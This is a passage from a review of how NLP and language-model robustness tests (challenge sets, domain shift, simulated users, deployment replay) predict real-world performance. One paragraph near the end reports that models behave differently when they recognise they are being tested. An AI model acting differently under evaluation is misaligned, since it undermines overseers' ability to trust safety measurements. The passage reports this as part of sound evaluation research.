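When Calderon and colleagues tested a single trained model on different domains, its score on its training domain hardly indicated how it would do on the others. For NLI, scores on new domains had an average rank correlation of −0.28 with scores on the training domain, but 0.82 with the scores of models trained on the new domain. Miller and colleagues' findings are compatible with this because they compared many models on the same new source. A standard score can predict which of 100 models will do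 best on Amazon reviews without predicting whether a given model will do worse on Amazon or on Reddit.

Calderon and colleagues also found that the scores of models prompted with a few examples usually dropped less than those of trained models. One task was to find the features of a product or service that a review mentions and classify the opinion about each. The best trained model's average score on this task fell from 74.4 on text from the same domain as its training data to 47.2 on text from other domains, while GPT-4's fell only from 51.0 to 47.9. As in the question-answering study, the smaller drop came mostly from a lower same-domain score.

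Their conclusion that challenge sets overstate the problem may not hold outside the domains they tested. For NLI, RoBERTa-large lost an average of only 1.5 points between domains, far less than models lose on HANS. But the domains were five genres of MNLI, such as fiction and travel guides. The same dataset project commissioned the hypotheses for all five, so a habit such as using "not" in contradictions probably appears in every genre. A model that relies on this shortcut can move between genres with little loss, but could lose more on text that nobody wrote to fit a label.

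### When the two kinds of test disagree

Gupta and colleagues collected 101 combinations of training and test data from published research and trained 19 models on the training sets. In 14 combinations where the test data came from a new source, at least one model with over 90% accuracy on its ordinary test lost no more than 3 points on the new data. They suggest that researchers stop using these combinations to study robustness, since good models no longer fail on them.

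Results on CheckList were much less favourable. It includes simple examples with known answers, small changes that should not affect the answer, and changes that should alter it. Gupta and colleagues used 53 such tests on models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. All 19 models scored above 89% on ordinary question pairs, but their accuracy on CheckList was as low as 51%. Larger models generally did better, but on seven of the tests no model exceeded 60%.

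It would be easy to read these results as a conflict between artificial tests and real data, but they mostly concern different tasks:

| Task | Tests with data from new sources | Challenge tests |
|---|---|---|
| sentiment | mostly no large loss | no large loss |
| NLI | no large loss from MNLI to SNLI, but a large one on DNLI | large losses on parts of HANS and on ANLI |
| duplicate questions | large losses on almost all | large losses |
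| reading comprehension | large losses | large losses on most |

Models for detecting duplicate questions show weaknesses on both kinds of test. The results clearly conflict only in NLI, where models trained on MNLI do well on SNLI but fail on parts of HANS.

This disagreement has at least two possible explanations. The kinds of pairs that mislead a model in HANS may be too rare in SNLI to affect its score, in which case the model should also do well on other text where such pairs are rare. Or SNLI may contain many of the same patterns as MNLI, so that the shortcuts still give the right answer. The model's success on SNLI would then be weak evidence of how well it handles text without those patterns. Researchers can distinguish the two by counting how often each pattern occurs in the new data and how often it misleads, and by measuring the model's accuracy on those items.

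Conversely, a model can pass every challenge test and fail on new data because nobody thought to test for the cause. The large losses on Reddit and Amazon passages suggest this risk, since the differences that Miller and colleagues could measure explained little of them.

### Large language models and real prompts

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare large language models' scores on artificial tests with results on real prompts or records of deployment, and none seems to do so for a pattern-based test. Most recent work measures how scores change when researchers alter existing benchmark questions. *Brittlebench* reports that scores fell by up to about 21% after changes that preserve the meaning, and that a single kind of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues also found that rankings changed. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, rose from 14th to 9th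 on SQuAD when the sentence structure changed.

Such changes in rank show that a benchmark's wording matters. Neither study tested the models on a sample of real prompts, so it is unclear which ranking is closer to what users would experience.

Other researchers have tried to make the changes more realistic. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* simulates typing errors from the keyboard layouts of different languages. Human reviewers checked that the errors looked real. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) uses more than 40,000 real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, but inserts them at a rate of 0.2, far higher than most people's error rate.

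A few studies compare artificial inputs with real ones, although they don't concern spurious patterns. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) examines systems that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. It found that generated questions were spread across the whole collection, whereas real users wrote short queries, often a single phrase, about a few urgent matters such as exam deadlines. A system can therefore score well on generated questions and still fail on the few pages its users need most.

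Researchers have also checked whether language models can stand in for users when testing AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Compared with real people, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score would not correct the error.

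### Forecasts from real ChatGPT conversations

The best available evidence from deployment comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It checks forecasts of undesired behaviour, rather than task accuracy, against what models did after release.

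In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, researchers take recent conversations, remove the older model's reply and have the new model write its own. Their forecast is the rate at which the new replies show a given kind of misbehaviour. After release, they measure the rate again in real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they made their predictions without knowing the outcomes.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A baseline built from challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

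One reason may be that challenging prompts make up a small part of what users write. Suppose that 1% of prompts are challenging, and that a new model lowers the error rate on them from 20% to 10% but raises it on all other prompts from 0.1% to 0.3%. Total errors would rise from about 30 to about 40 per 10,000 prompts, although someone who tested only the challenging prompts would have expected an improvement.

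Another possible reason is that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models identified replayed conversations as tests about as often as they identified real traffic as tests, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

The 54% baseline used prompts selected for difficulty, not prompts in which a known pattern points to the wrong answer, so it does not show whether HANS or HateCheck scores predict performance on real text. The comparison also covers only large changes, and predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a rate. The conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the study excluded business customers and programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API. Replaying conversations is also harder when a model uses tools, because its behaviour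 then depends on files and other things outside the conversation.

Researchers could adapt the method to test for a shortcut. They would select real conversations that contain the pattern, replay them with several models, and compare the error rates with the models' scores on a pattern-based test. This would measure both how often the pattern occurs and how often it misleads the models. But most researchers have no access to such conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public chat collections could be used instead.
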